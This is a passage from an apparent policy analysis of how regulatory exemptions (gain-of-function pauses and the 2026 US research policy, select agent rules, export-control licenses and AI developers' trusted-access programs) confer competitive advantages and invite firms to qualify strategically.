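The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that managed the grant, wrote to EcoHealth on May 28 that part of the research appeared to fall under the pause. NIAID (2016) said it could not release the next year's money, due on June 1, until it had settled the question. It gave EcoHealth 15 days to send its own determination of whether the work was covered, with a detailed explanation. If it was, EcoHealth could redesign the experiments or remove them and renegotiate the budget.

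EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied on June 8 that the pause did not apply. He also proposed the growth threshold. If a chimera grew more than ten times as well as the virus it was built from, EcoHealth would stop experimenting with it and tell NIAID. On July 7 NIAID agreed that the pause did not cover the work. It reasoned that the added genes came from distantly related bat viruses and that similar chimeras had proved less harmful than SARS. It made Daszak's threshold a condition of the grant.

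The number measured only part of the danger, although fixing it in advance was better than arguing after the results were in. NIAID had asked whether the chimeras would be more harmful or more transmissible than the natural SARS and MERS viruses, but the condition compared their growth with that of the parent virus. If a chimera had made mice much sicker but grown only five times as well as the parent virus, EcoHealth could have continued. In a *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), members of Congress complained that EcoHealth had never specified how it would measure harm in mice and that NIH had not asked.

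NIH told Congress in October 2021 that mice infected with one chimeric virus had become sicker than those infected with the parent virus, and that EcoHealth had not reported this immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had included the result in its April 2018 annual report. NIH also wanted the Wuhan laboratory's records. In January 2022, NIH's deputy director gave EcoHealth until the 14th to provide any that were forthcoming and warned that NIH could terminate the award (Lauer, 2022).

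A year later the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, found that EcoHealth had filed one progress report almost two years late and that NIH had not followed up promptly. The inspector general concluded that weak monitoring had limited NIH's ability to understand the research and correct problems. The department suspended EcoHealth's funding in 2024 and in January 2025 barred it from federal funding for five years.

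EcoHealth had an obvious financial reason to argue that the pause didn't cover its work. But the letters don't show strategic qualification, because EcoHealth was answering a question from NIAID, which knew what the experiments were. The weakness was in the procedure, which relied on the grantee to supply the facts, the first judgment and the safety threshold, and to report any breach of that threshold.

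A separate proposal comes closer to designing a project to avoid a rule. In *Project DEFUSE*, Daszak asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund inserting parts of newly found bat viruses into two known ones. The summary described the two known viruses as "exempt from dual-use and gain of function concerns" because they were not the SARS virus itself. Choosing them could have been a real precaution, since a bat virus that has never caused an outbreak may well be safer to work with, but it would also have made the proposal easier to approve. DARPA did not fund the project.

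### P3CO and its exclusions

The pause ended when the health department adopted the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. While the department was working on it, scientists couldn't always find out what they were allowed to do. Li, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, asked NIAID twice in March whether a collaborator could proceed with proposed research on SARS-like viruses (Li, 2017). The program officer replied that the committee hadn't met and that the matter was "a little bit of a gray area".

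Under P3CO, a funding agency such as NIAID had to refer a project to a department-level committee if it expected the work to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a germ made more transmissible or virulent that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. The framework excluded vaccine development and production, as well as surveillance work such as collecting and sequencing viruses.

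The exclusions had a sensible purpose. Flu vaccine makers, for example, need fast-growing strains before winter, and if every such strain had to go through a federal committee, the delay could lead to deaths. But the exclusions depended on what the work was for, which doesn't affect how dangerous a virus is if it escapes. They also gave a scientist with a borderline project a reason to describe it as vaccine research.

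By early 2023 only three projects had reached the department's committee. Perhaps very little research was dangerous enough, or perhaps the definition was too narrow and the exclusions too broad. The funding agencies may also have referred too few projects. NIH did not refer the EcoHealth grant because it had concluded that the chimeras would not meet the definition. An agency that has already chosen to fund a project has some reason to reach that conclusion, because a referral delays the work and implies that the agency may have chosen badly.

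In 2023, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, recommended dropping the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work. Most of this work would still have been outside the rules because it doesn't make a pathogen more dangerous. The change would have affected the few projects that needed the exclusions to avoid review.

### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 funding ban

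In May 2024 the White House published a policy that merged P3CO with older rules on dual-use biology and gave universities a year to prepare. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement. NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, although research institutions had already written plans to comply with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

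The order required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to report any exceptions to the White House science office. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) said the agency would accept no new applications for such work and asked researchers to check their own projects for it. Reason (2025) noted in September that the deadlines for a new policy had passed and alleged that NIH was still funding risky virology.

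The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on July 20, 2026. It lists seven outcomes of concern, including making a germ more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers any germ or biological toxin, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus.

| Research | Treatment under the 2026 policy |
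|---|---|
| Seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving a listed outcome, and could seriously harm society | No federal funding |
| Could potentially have such an outcome and cause such harm | Federal funding only after an independent body has reviewed it and advised that it isn't in the banned category |
| Purely computational, including the design of new biological agents | Not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern |
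| Privately funded, at an institution that also receives federal life science money | Not banned, but the institution must report banned or potentially banned kinds of work every year |
| Privately funded, at an institution without federal money | Voluntary compliance, though ignoring the policy may hurt later applications for federal funds |

Surveillance and vaccine research no longer have a blanket exclusion. Reviewers weigh the possible medical benefit against the possible harm, roughly as the NSABB wanted. Urgent work gets a review in 30 days instead of 90 if its benefits exceed its risks and it either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. Only the head of an agency or a representative can request the faster review, after consulting two White House officials, so it may be easier to get for scientists whose work the agency already knows.

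Researchers still classify their own projects first. If a scientist says a project might have a listed outcome, it must wait for a risk assessment. Otherwise it can usually proceed. To discourage false answers, the independent body may audit up to 25 percent of the negative ones each year, and a laboratory that commits a violation can lose its federal life science funding for up to five years. Suppose a laboratory gets $1 million a year in this funding and a three-month review would waste $250,000 of it. If auditors check one negative answer in four, catch every false one, and impose the full five-year penalty, lying has an expected cost of $1.25 million. If they check one in fifty, the expected cost falls to $100,000, which is less than the cost of the review.

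The main gap in the policy is that it doesn't cover privately funded research. A company that takes no federal funds can run an experiment that a university can't get a grant for, provided it obeys other laws, such as those on possessing dangerous pathogens. The government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop such research everywhere. Until that legislation passes, the policy gives privately funded laboratories an advantage in this small area, with no stated safety reason.

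SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the wording will cause confusion. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall saw it as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. Both spoke in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature republished by the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The feature also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

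NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the suspended projects can't go through the new review until agencies publish their instructions and the independent body is running. The instructions were due by November 17. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the projects as paused and told researchers to watch for the instructions. Some of these scientists have waited about a year and a half to learn whether the ban applies to them.

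### What the select agent rules did to research

An older set of rules offers better evidence on costs. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress tightened control of "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax and Ebola. Only registered laboratories and vetted staff may work with them. Registration is in effect a safety exemption, since it lets a laboratory keep what others may not legally possess.

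In a 2010 study of the effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted the papers on anthrax and Ebola per $1 million of US research funding before and after 2002. The figure fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola, but stayed the same for a comparison organism, according to Discover's *Study: Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive*.

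Discover attributes much of the increase to record-keeping, because laboratories had to document how they moved, guarded and used each agent. The rules probably don't explain all of it. Federal spending on defense against biological weapons grew enormously after 2001, and some of it paid for buildings and equipment that would take years to lead to a paper. Funding for the comparison organism didn't grow in the same way, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the money.

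The rules did not drive scientists out of the field overall. The total number of papers rose, new authors kept arriving, and more organizations took part in joint research than before. But collaboration with foreign scientists was harder, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act* lists restrictions on it among the laws' effects. Even a growing field can produce less than it should, and two scientists cited in *Pathogen Security* feared that the rules might hold back research on vaccines and treatments and leave the public more vulnerable.

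Dias and colleagues found that select agent research didn't gather in a few "gatekeeper institutions", according to a summary reposted by Goyda (2010) in *Security Rules Made Bioagent Research Costlier, Study Finds*. Many people had expected it to, because fixed costs ought to favor large institutions. If guards, locks and record-keeping cost $400,000 a year, a university with 20 select agent projects pays $20,000 for each, while a college with two pays $200,000 for each.

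The large increase in funding may explain this, since it could pay for a newcomer's security as well as its research. The same rules might have pushed out small laboratories if budgets had been flat. Dias and colleagues also studied co-authorship, which doesn't show whether large universities received a bigger share of the grants.

Under the 2026 policy, an institution that does potentially dangerous work needs a designated contact, annual training and a review panel of at least five qualified people with no conflicts of interest. One passage seems to require the panel at every institution with federal life science funding, even if it does no such work. A research institute with a dozen biologists, most of whom work together, would probably have to recruit panel members from outside, while a large medical school can easily find five independent experts on its own staff.

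### How far the comparison with AI goes

Most applicants in these cases were scientists with grants who wanted to keep their funding and to publish first, because credit for a discovery goes mainly to whoever reports it first. Publication also limits how long their head start lasts, since rivals can read the paper and build on it. A security vendor with early access to a model can sell what it learns without publishing it, so it has more to gain from an exemption and more reason to exaggerate its case for one.

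The government also had leverage over these scientists that it lacks over AI companies. Losing federal grants for five years could close a university laboratory, but an AI developer funded by investors and customers could survive without them. A developer has similar leverage over its own users because it can close their accounts.

Both fields rely on the applicant's word. EcoHealth judged its own experiments, much as companies that apply for access to biology models vouch for their own controls. The reviewers' interests are also similar. NIAID had to decide whether to restrict research it had chosen to fund, and an AI developer has to decide whether to admit customers who will pay it. Under the 2026 policy, the funding agency still decides, but only after a recommendation from a separate body whose members must have no conflicts of interest. No AI developer's trusted access program has an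 equivalent, although the government helps review some applications to Anthropic's program.

Both fields also produce surprises. The 2014 pause applied to experiments that scientists expected to make a virus more dangerous, and NIH called the result in EcoHealth's mice unexpected. Mythos Preview's hacking skill was also unplanned. When an exemption depends on what the applicant expects to happen, someone who doesn't have to wait for the applicant to report the results should check again once they are in.

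## License exceptions in export control

Export controls restrict the sale of dual-use goods, software and know-how to foreign buyers who might put them to military use. Unlike most pathogen researchers, exporters compete for sales, and a firm that can ship while its rival waits for permission may win the order. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US system. In June 2026, the department used the same body of law to restrict Anthropic's models.

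### How a license works

An exporter first checks whether its product is on the Commerce Control List, which described about 2,400 dual-use items in 2008. If the product needs a license for the buyer's country, the exporter files an application naming the item, the buyer and the intended use. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review it. *Export Controls* (2008), a Government Accountability Office audit, explains that reviewers also consider the quantity and whether the buyer could get the same item from another country. They can ask Commerce to check on the buyer before or after shipment, and they often attach conditions, such as a limit on how advanced the chips made with an exported machine can be.

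An ordinary license covers specified items from one American seller to one buyer. A factory with 20 American suppliers may therefore depend on 20 or more applications, all filed by other companies. Under a license exception, the exporter doesn't have to apply. It decides for itself whether it meets the published conditions, keeps records, and risks a penalty if it is wrong.

Most of an exception's value comes from avoiding the wait for a license. BIS estimates in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) that the application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. If a new machine would earn a chip plant $100,000 a day and its supplier had to wait 60 days for a license, the plant would lose $6 million compared with a rival whose supplier could ship immediately.

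### The Validated End-User program

In June 2007, the Commerce Department created Validated End-User (VEU) status for companies in China, and later extended it to India. Suppliers can ship approved items to a VEU company's approved sites without getting licenses. VEU status is legally a "general authorization", not a license exception. Its commercial effect is similar, but it applies only to named buyers.

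The security argument for the program was that Commerce would spend less time on familiar buyers and could examine unfamiliar ones more closely. Commerce also intended the program to give approved companies a competitive advantage. According to GAO's summary, Commerce expected it to promote trade, partly by letting those companies "obtain items more easily than their domestic competitors".

An applicant had to list the items it wanted and the sites that would receive them, promise to use the items only for civilian purposes, and agree to visits by US officials. It also needed records that could prove how it had used the equipment. Commerce examined its ownership, business and compliance history, and had intelligence agencies vet everyone involved. A committee from several departments then had to approve the company unanimously, though a majority could later revoke the approval.

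The first five companies won approval in October 2007. In the year before the program began, they had imported nearly $54.3 million of licensed American goods, about 18 percent of all licensed US exports to China, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson. Commerce aimed the program at large buyers because approving them would eliminate the most license applications. A long history of licensed imports was also good evidence of reliability, which a new or small Chinese manufacturer couldn't offer. The committee knew the first five companies so well that it approved them without visiting.

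GAO's main criticism was that Commerce might not notice if a company misused its equipment. Commerce planned to review each company's records every six months and to visit if necessary. But Chinese companies needed their government's permission to host foreign export control inspections, and the United States had no agreement with China on visits under the program. Commerce tried to rely on a 2004 agreement, but it required a statement from the Chinese government about each buyer's shipments, which added paperwork to a program meant to reduce it. Commerce also had no final procedures for choosing which companies to visit or for conducting the visits.

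GAO recommended suspending the program until Commerce solved these problems. Commerce disagreed, arguing that the 2004 agreement and its general inspection procedures were adequate. That December, The Washington Times (2008) reported that BIS had drafted a rule to suspend the program, but the program survived. BIS disputed the story, though it conceded that it might suspend the program if it couldn't formalize the site checks, as the export lawyer Clif Burns (2008) noted.

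The early commercial gains were small. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved to receive chipmaking equipment or materials under the program had received any that way. The program accounted for about 6 percent of exports of such equipment to China. One company blamed a downturn in its industry, and another was still upgrading its administrative systems. A third said some suppliers kept using their existing licenses to avoid the Chinese government statement.

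### Samsung and SK Hynix

VEU status became much more valuable after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make many of their memory chips there. In 2023 the Biden administration let their Chinese plants receive most American equipment, software and technology without a license. BIS said this would secure the supply of chips and strengthen the partnership with South Korea, so diplomacy now mattered as much as vetting in granting the exemption.

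The Trump administration announced in August 2025 that it would end the arrangement. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) pointed out that no American-owned plant had the same privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that such loopholes "put U.S. companies at a competitive disadvantage". BIS gave no figures to support this claim and didn't name an American company that had sought the status and failed to get it. There may have been few candidates. Intel, for example, had sold its Dalian plant to SK Hynix in a deal completed in 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

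The companies lost their status on December 31, 2025. BIS expected 1,000 more license applications a year as a result. It intended to approve licenses to run the companies' existing plants, but not to expand or upgrade them. The companies had 120 days to get licenses, but they had no formal opportunity to object before the decision because the law didn't require BIS to invite public comment.

The replacement was milder than this suggested. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reports that both companies received annual licenses. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also got one for its plant in Nanjing, and said it wouldn't need "individual vendor licenses" (quoted in Cao, 2025, *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*). If the Korean licenses work the same way, the companies kept most of the convenience of VEU status, and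 BIS may never have received its 1,000 extra applications. But they lost certainty, because the government can now change the terms or refuse renewal each year.

By October 2026 Samsung and SK Hynix were upgrading their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory chips, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), which cites Reuters. Samsung said it was working closely with Washington. It is unclear how the work fits BIS's earlier position on upgrades. The administration may have relaxed its policy, or the upgrades may not have needed newly licensed equipment.

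SK Hynix had more trouble in Dalian, where the US government was holding back approval for American equipment (Wang, 2026, *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*). Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two chip plants in New York (TechSpot, 2026, *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans*), which SK Hynix hoped to fund partly with revenue from an expanded Dalian plant. In December, Solidigm gave up its option to lease the New York site, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*). Solidigm may have had other reasons too. Still, when a named firm has to renew its permission every year, the renewal can easily become part of bargaining over matters unrelated to whether a machine is safe to export, such as factories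 in New York.

### Intrusion software and security research

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of dual-use items to control. Each member applies the lists through its own laws, and GAO notes that one member may approve a sale that another has refused. In 2013, amid concern about companies selling spyware to repressive governments, the members added tools for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defenses to take data or run an attacker's instructions. They also added the technology for developing intrusion software. This second control caused most of the problems, because a researcher who explains how an exploit works shares some of the knowledge that a spyware company needs.

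In May 2015, BIS published a US draft that would have required a license for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Researchers objected that they would need permission to report a flaw to a foreign software company, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office, which US law can treat as an export. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licenses. BIS received well over 200 comments and never put the draft into effect.

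Japan's version of the control caused similar problems that year. HP withdrew from sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo after its lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the rules, according to the organizer, Dragos Ruiu. An independent researcher couldn't have afforded that much legal advice and would have had to stay away or risk breaking the rules.

The United States went back to the other members, and in December 2017 they excluded two activities from the controls on technology. One is vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. The other is cyber incident response, which means giving necessary information about an attack to those responsible for dealing with it. A student, a five-person company and Google can all use these exclusions on the same terms. The exclusions don't cover a broker who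 sells an exploit to a buyer that plans to use it rather than fix the flaw, but a researcher can still earn a bounty from the software's maker.

The United States issued its own rule in 2021. It included License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which covers tools as well as technology and took effect in March 2022. Exporters can use ACE without applying for it or notifying BIS. They can send covered items to most countries, with tighter limits on government customers in many countries and on private customers in places such as China and Russia. Private customers there can still receive items for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. An exporter can't use ACE if it has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without the system owner's permission. Unlike the section 1201 exemption for security research, ACE doesn't expire every three years.

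ACE takes little effort to use when the purpose is obvious. In harder cases, a small company has to classify its product correctly, work out whether a foreign customer counts as part of a government, and keep its records for five years. BIS can check compliance only afterwards, if at all. There don't seem to be public figures on who uses ACE, or a public case of someone falsely claiming to be disclosing a vulnerability. The lack of cases is weak evidence of honesty, since exporters don't report these shipments.

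The American delay probably affected competition. The European Union began applying the 2013 control at the end of 2014, so for about seven years European sellers of intrusion tools needed licenses that their American competitors often didn't. The American advantage was incomplete because encryption controls already covered many of these tools.

### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a BIS rule that would have controlled exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. Eighteen allies and partners could buy the chips fairly freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, would generally get none. Everyone else could buy limited amounts, measured in total processing performance (TPP), which reflects how much calculation a chip can do. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export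 Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the main permissions, and JD Supra gives more of the conditions.

| Permission | What it depended on | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Authorization | The buyer's country and headquarters | Exports to the 18 allies and partners, with a certification sent to BIS in advance for very large shipments |
| Advanced Compute Manufacturing | The activity | Exports to private companies for developing, producing or storing chips, if the chips were ultimately for customers without ties to embargoed countries |
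| Low Processing Performance | The quantity | Up to 26.9 million TPP for a buyer outside the embargoed countries |
| Universal VEU status | The firm | A single authorization to build data centers in many countries |

The AI diffusion rule's exception for small orders would have let a foreign university or start-up buy up to 26.9 million TPP of chips without a long application. The White House estimated this limit at about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The exception could have tempted a larger buyer to set up ten companies and order 1,700 chips for each.

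Universal VEU status would have suited the largest cloud companies best. Only companies from the United States and certain allies could get it, and they could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group. A company with data centers on four continents could stay under that limit, but a start-up whose only data center was in Brazil would have exceeded it and needed a separate authorization for that country. The limit's security purpose was to keep most of the chips in places where the United States trusted the authorities.

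Nobody found out who would have profited from the rule. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, according to a later GAO decision. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS stopped enforcing it but left it on the books for another 18 months, so companies had to guess which parts still mattered. In May 2026, BIS had to clarify that the foreign offices of Chinese companies still needed licenses for advanced chips, as they had since 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* adds that the guidance somewhat reassured "bona fide operators" of data centers. Such uncertainty tends to favor companies that can afford specialist lawyers.

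### Chip licenses in late 2026

Exporters still need a license to sell advanced AI chips to China, but some now have a better chance of getting one. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay orders from American customers. An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

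The conditions are meant to keep China's computing capacity below that of the United States, but two of them also favor established sellers. The chip had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out on January 15, so a rival that launched an equally powerful chip in March can't use the easier review. An exporter's shipments of a chip to China also can't exceed half of its shipments to American customers. A hypothetical company that sells 400,000 units in the United States can seek licenses for up to 200,000, while one that sells 4,000 can seek licenses for up to 2,000.

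In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the restrictions by using American chips in foreign data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a license if it knows a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. By the White House's earlier conversion, that is about 760 advanced chips.

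The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts sales to qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States, provided the exporter reports them. A qualifying American cloud company building a data center in Malaysia can therefore get chips without waiting for a license, while a Malaysian competitor must wait for one even if its security is better. As with Anthropic's biology program, a company's home country is a relevant but crude measure of risk, and using it gives American cloud companies an advantage in five growing markets. The exemption took effect only on November 19, so there are no figures yet on its commercial effect.

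### Evidence on costs and company size

Fixed compliance costs ought to favor large exporters, but the official documents contain almost no data on whether they do. BIS mostly counts the time spent completing forms. For the January 2026 rule, it predicted 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work, or about 17 minutes per application. That can't be enough time to collect sales figures, arrange laboratory tests and document a foreign customer's security. Agencies normally have to analyze how a new rule affects small businesses. The law exempted both this rule and the one that ended VEU status for the Korean companies, and BIS prepared no analysis for either.

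The remaining evidence is indirect. HP's legal bill suggests that merely understanding a rule can be expensive, and the first VEU holders were large buyers. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing approval times and export growth for large and small firms before and after an exemption changed. BIS has the license records for much of this comparison but doesn't seem to have published one.

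### Permission for an activity and permission for a firm

An exception tied to an activity, such as ACE or the one for chip manufacturing, is open to every firm that does the activity, so it gives each user little advantage over rivals. The government also doesn't have to predict which firms will matter. The November rule kept the exception for chip manufacturing while rescinding most of the diffusion rule.

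A dishonest firm can exploit an activity-based exception by describing its work to fit. The exception for vulnerability disclosure is fairly hard to abuse this way because the information has to go to someone who can fix the flaw. Rules about a product's technical features may be easier to evade, as a second change in November illustrates.

US rules presume that a logic chip made with sufficiently advanced technology is a restricted AI chip. Designers with approved status can avoid this presumption. Other designers could rely on the manufacturer's own checks, or have one of 24 approved packaging companies confirm that the finished chip was below a transistor limit, normally 30 billion. Smaller designers were the main users of these alternatives, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean technology newspaper. The government feared that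 Chinese investors would set up disguised companies in Southeast Asia and split up their designs to stay below the limit. This would be strategic qualification, but the newspaper reports no proven case.

The November rule closed both alternatives to designers that are based in China, Russia, the five newly controlled countries and some others, or are owned by companies based there. These designers can now qualify only through approved status. A small, honest chip designer in Singapore, for example, can no longer get an exemption based on the chips it makes and needs approval as a company instead.

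Approving firms individually makes sense when a mistake would be dangerous and the activity is hard to observe from outside. Officials can check a firm's owners and history, inspect its sites, and revoke its approval if it breaks the rules. But the VEU program didn't guarantee good inspections, and approved firms had an advantage that their competitors couldn't get just by behaving equally well.

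## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nobody has measured how much profit any of the eight exemptions earned its holders. The evidence shows only earlier signs of advantage, such as more flaws repaired, more money from investors or a shorter wait for equipment. The evidence of strategic qualification is even weaker. In the last column of the table, "none public" means only that no evidence has been made public.

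| Case | Who grants it | Who may hold it | Check on purpose | Length of head start | Carry-over allowed | Evidence of advantage | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that find software flaws | Anthropic, OpenAI | Invited firms at first, now also approved applicants | Identity checks, proof of security work, monitoring | About six months for Glasswing's launch partners | Skills and fixes; products with separate approval | Strong for security work, none for sales | None public |
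| US approved lists | The government, with developers | Organizations on unpublished lists | Not published | 12 days for GPT-5.6, over three months for Mythos 5 | No published limit | Access gap documented, gain unmeasured | Predicted only |
| Building rival AI models | Anthropic | Anthropic | None by outsiders | As long as the limit lasts | Unlimited | Faster research documented, the limit's share unmeasured | Alleged by critics |
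| Biology models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Vetted organizations | Mostly the applicant's own statements | Not known | Discoveries, but no products built on GPT-Rosalind | Weak | None public |
| Testing AI systems | Developers, Librarian of Congress | Anyone who meets the conditions | Afterward, often by the developer | Little or none | Skills, and findings after a delay | None | Favoritism alleged |
| Research exemptions and sandboxes | Legislatures, regulators | Any developer that qualifies | The vendor's documents, or a written plan | Until release or exit; up to ten years under the US bill | Trained models and lessons | Modest and mixed, from British finance | Only possible |
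| Pathogen research | US funding agencies | Scientists with grants | The scientist's own assessment, then agency review | Up to 38 months under the 2014 pause | Papers and later grants | Unmeasured | One ambiguous proposal |
| Export control | Commerce Department | Named firms, or anyone doing an exempt activity | Vetting and visits, or records checked later | The wait for each license | Goods made with the imports | Intended by officials, small at first | Feared by officials, none proven |

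Almost every gatekeeper in the table relies on what applicants write about themselves. OpenAI asks the person requesting GPT-Rosalind to certify that the form is accurate. Anthropic lets organizations attest to their own security controls, even for its most sensitive cybersecurity tier. Self-reporting is hard to avoid because outsiders can't see an applicant's purpose.

Gatekeepers can still monitor what holders do. Anthropic normally stores data from everyone in its Cyber Verification Program to look for misuse, but organizations already exempt from data storage for its strongest models can keep that exemption for internal work, which makes their conduct harder to check.

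### Where the advantage is largest

An exemption is most valuable when the exempt use is also the commercial use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes the model's purpose as speeding up the early stages of discovery, which is what a drug company needs to beat its rivals to a patent. The overlap is even closer when Anthropic uses its own models to build their successors, because the exempt work and the product are the same.

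The advantage is smallest where exemption holders must share their results. A researcher who relies on the export exception for vulnerability disclosure has to tell someone who can fix the flaw. A virologist who publishes first gets the credit but also gives competitors the method.

Project Glasswing began between these extremes and has moved toward the commercial one. The partners' first repairs helped anyone who installed the updates. By August, carry-over was part of the plan, as Anthropic was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into the products they sell. This could help hospitals and utilities that couldn't run the model well themselves, but it also means vendors with Mythos 5 in their products can take customers from those without it.

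The EU AI Act may discourage researchers from sharing their models. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that publishing a model alongside a scientific paper could end the model's research exemption and trigger the Act's duties. A company that keeps its prototype secret avoids this risk. If that reading is right, the exemption is safest for firms that share the least, and it can fail to protect the academics it was meant for.

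The value of a head start depends on how fast the field moves as well as how long the head start lasts. Glasswing's launch partners had about six months between the announcement and the date applications opened for Mythos models, and Anthropic wrote that many had already used the model for several weeks. During those six months, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 2014 pause on virus research lasted about three years, but a single large research grant can run longer than that.

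Exemption holders can also lose part of their head start to their own bureaucracy. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, describes asking a US university whether supervised students could use a 25-seat AI workspace that a developer had awarded. University policy required asking even about free tools. Eighteen days later, the only response had been an automatic ticket. This is one request at one university, but a company with lawyers and a purchasing department used to such requests would probably have started sooner. Two organizations approved on the same day can therefore get very different amounts of use from the same exemption.

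### Five ways to qualify strategically

| Strategy | Case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling the work | Calling risky virus research vaccine development to escape federal review | Only possible |
| Setting up a unit that qualifies for the whole firm | Using a small security team to get a company into Anthropic's verification program | Only possible |
| Staying formally in research or preview | Giving employers a hiring tool as a "research preview" under the EU AI Act | Only possible |
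| Helping to write the threshold | EcoHealth proposing the growth limit for its own viruses | Documented, though the motive isn't |
| Using standing or contacts | Getting into OpenAI's researcher programs by knowing its employees | Alleged |

Relabeling has a long history outside AI. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. One of their examples is Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. They also mention companies that defended profitable uses of other people's patents as "experimental" and lost. A label is not enough once a court examines the work itself, but that happens only if someone brings a case.

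AI firms have a moderate incentive to game the rules. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. They found little documentation of firms gaming the Act by mid-2025, but this is weak evidence that firms are honest, because the duties for high-risk systems hadn't begun.

The part of a company that qualifies for an exemption could be small. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval for the lowest cybersecurity tier covers every user, so a company with two security engineers and 30 other employees gets it for all 32. The company would gain little, because approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards and the public Fable models do most other work about as well. The higher tiers are more valuable, but only members of the team named in the application may use them, and approval doesn't extend to the company's other accounts.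 A security firm could still get approval for its own systems and quietly use the access for paying clients, but that would break the terms and could lose the firm its access.

Calling a product a preview is usually innocent. OpenAI calls GPT-Rosalind a research preview on its request page although drug companies use it for real work, and nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the name to avoid a law. Yew and colleagues describe a subtler version of the strategy, in which a company moves work into an exempt research division knowing that some of the data or models will leak into its products. The company can do this without lying about the research, as long as it avoids asking where the results went.

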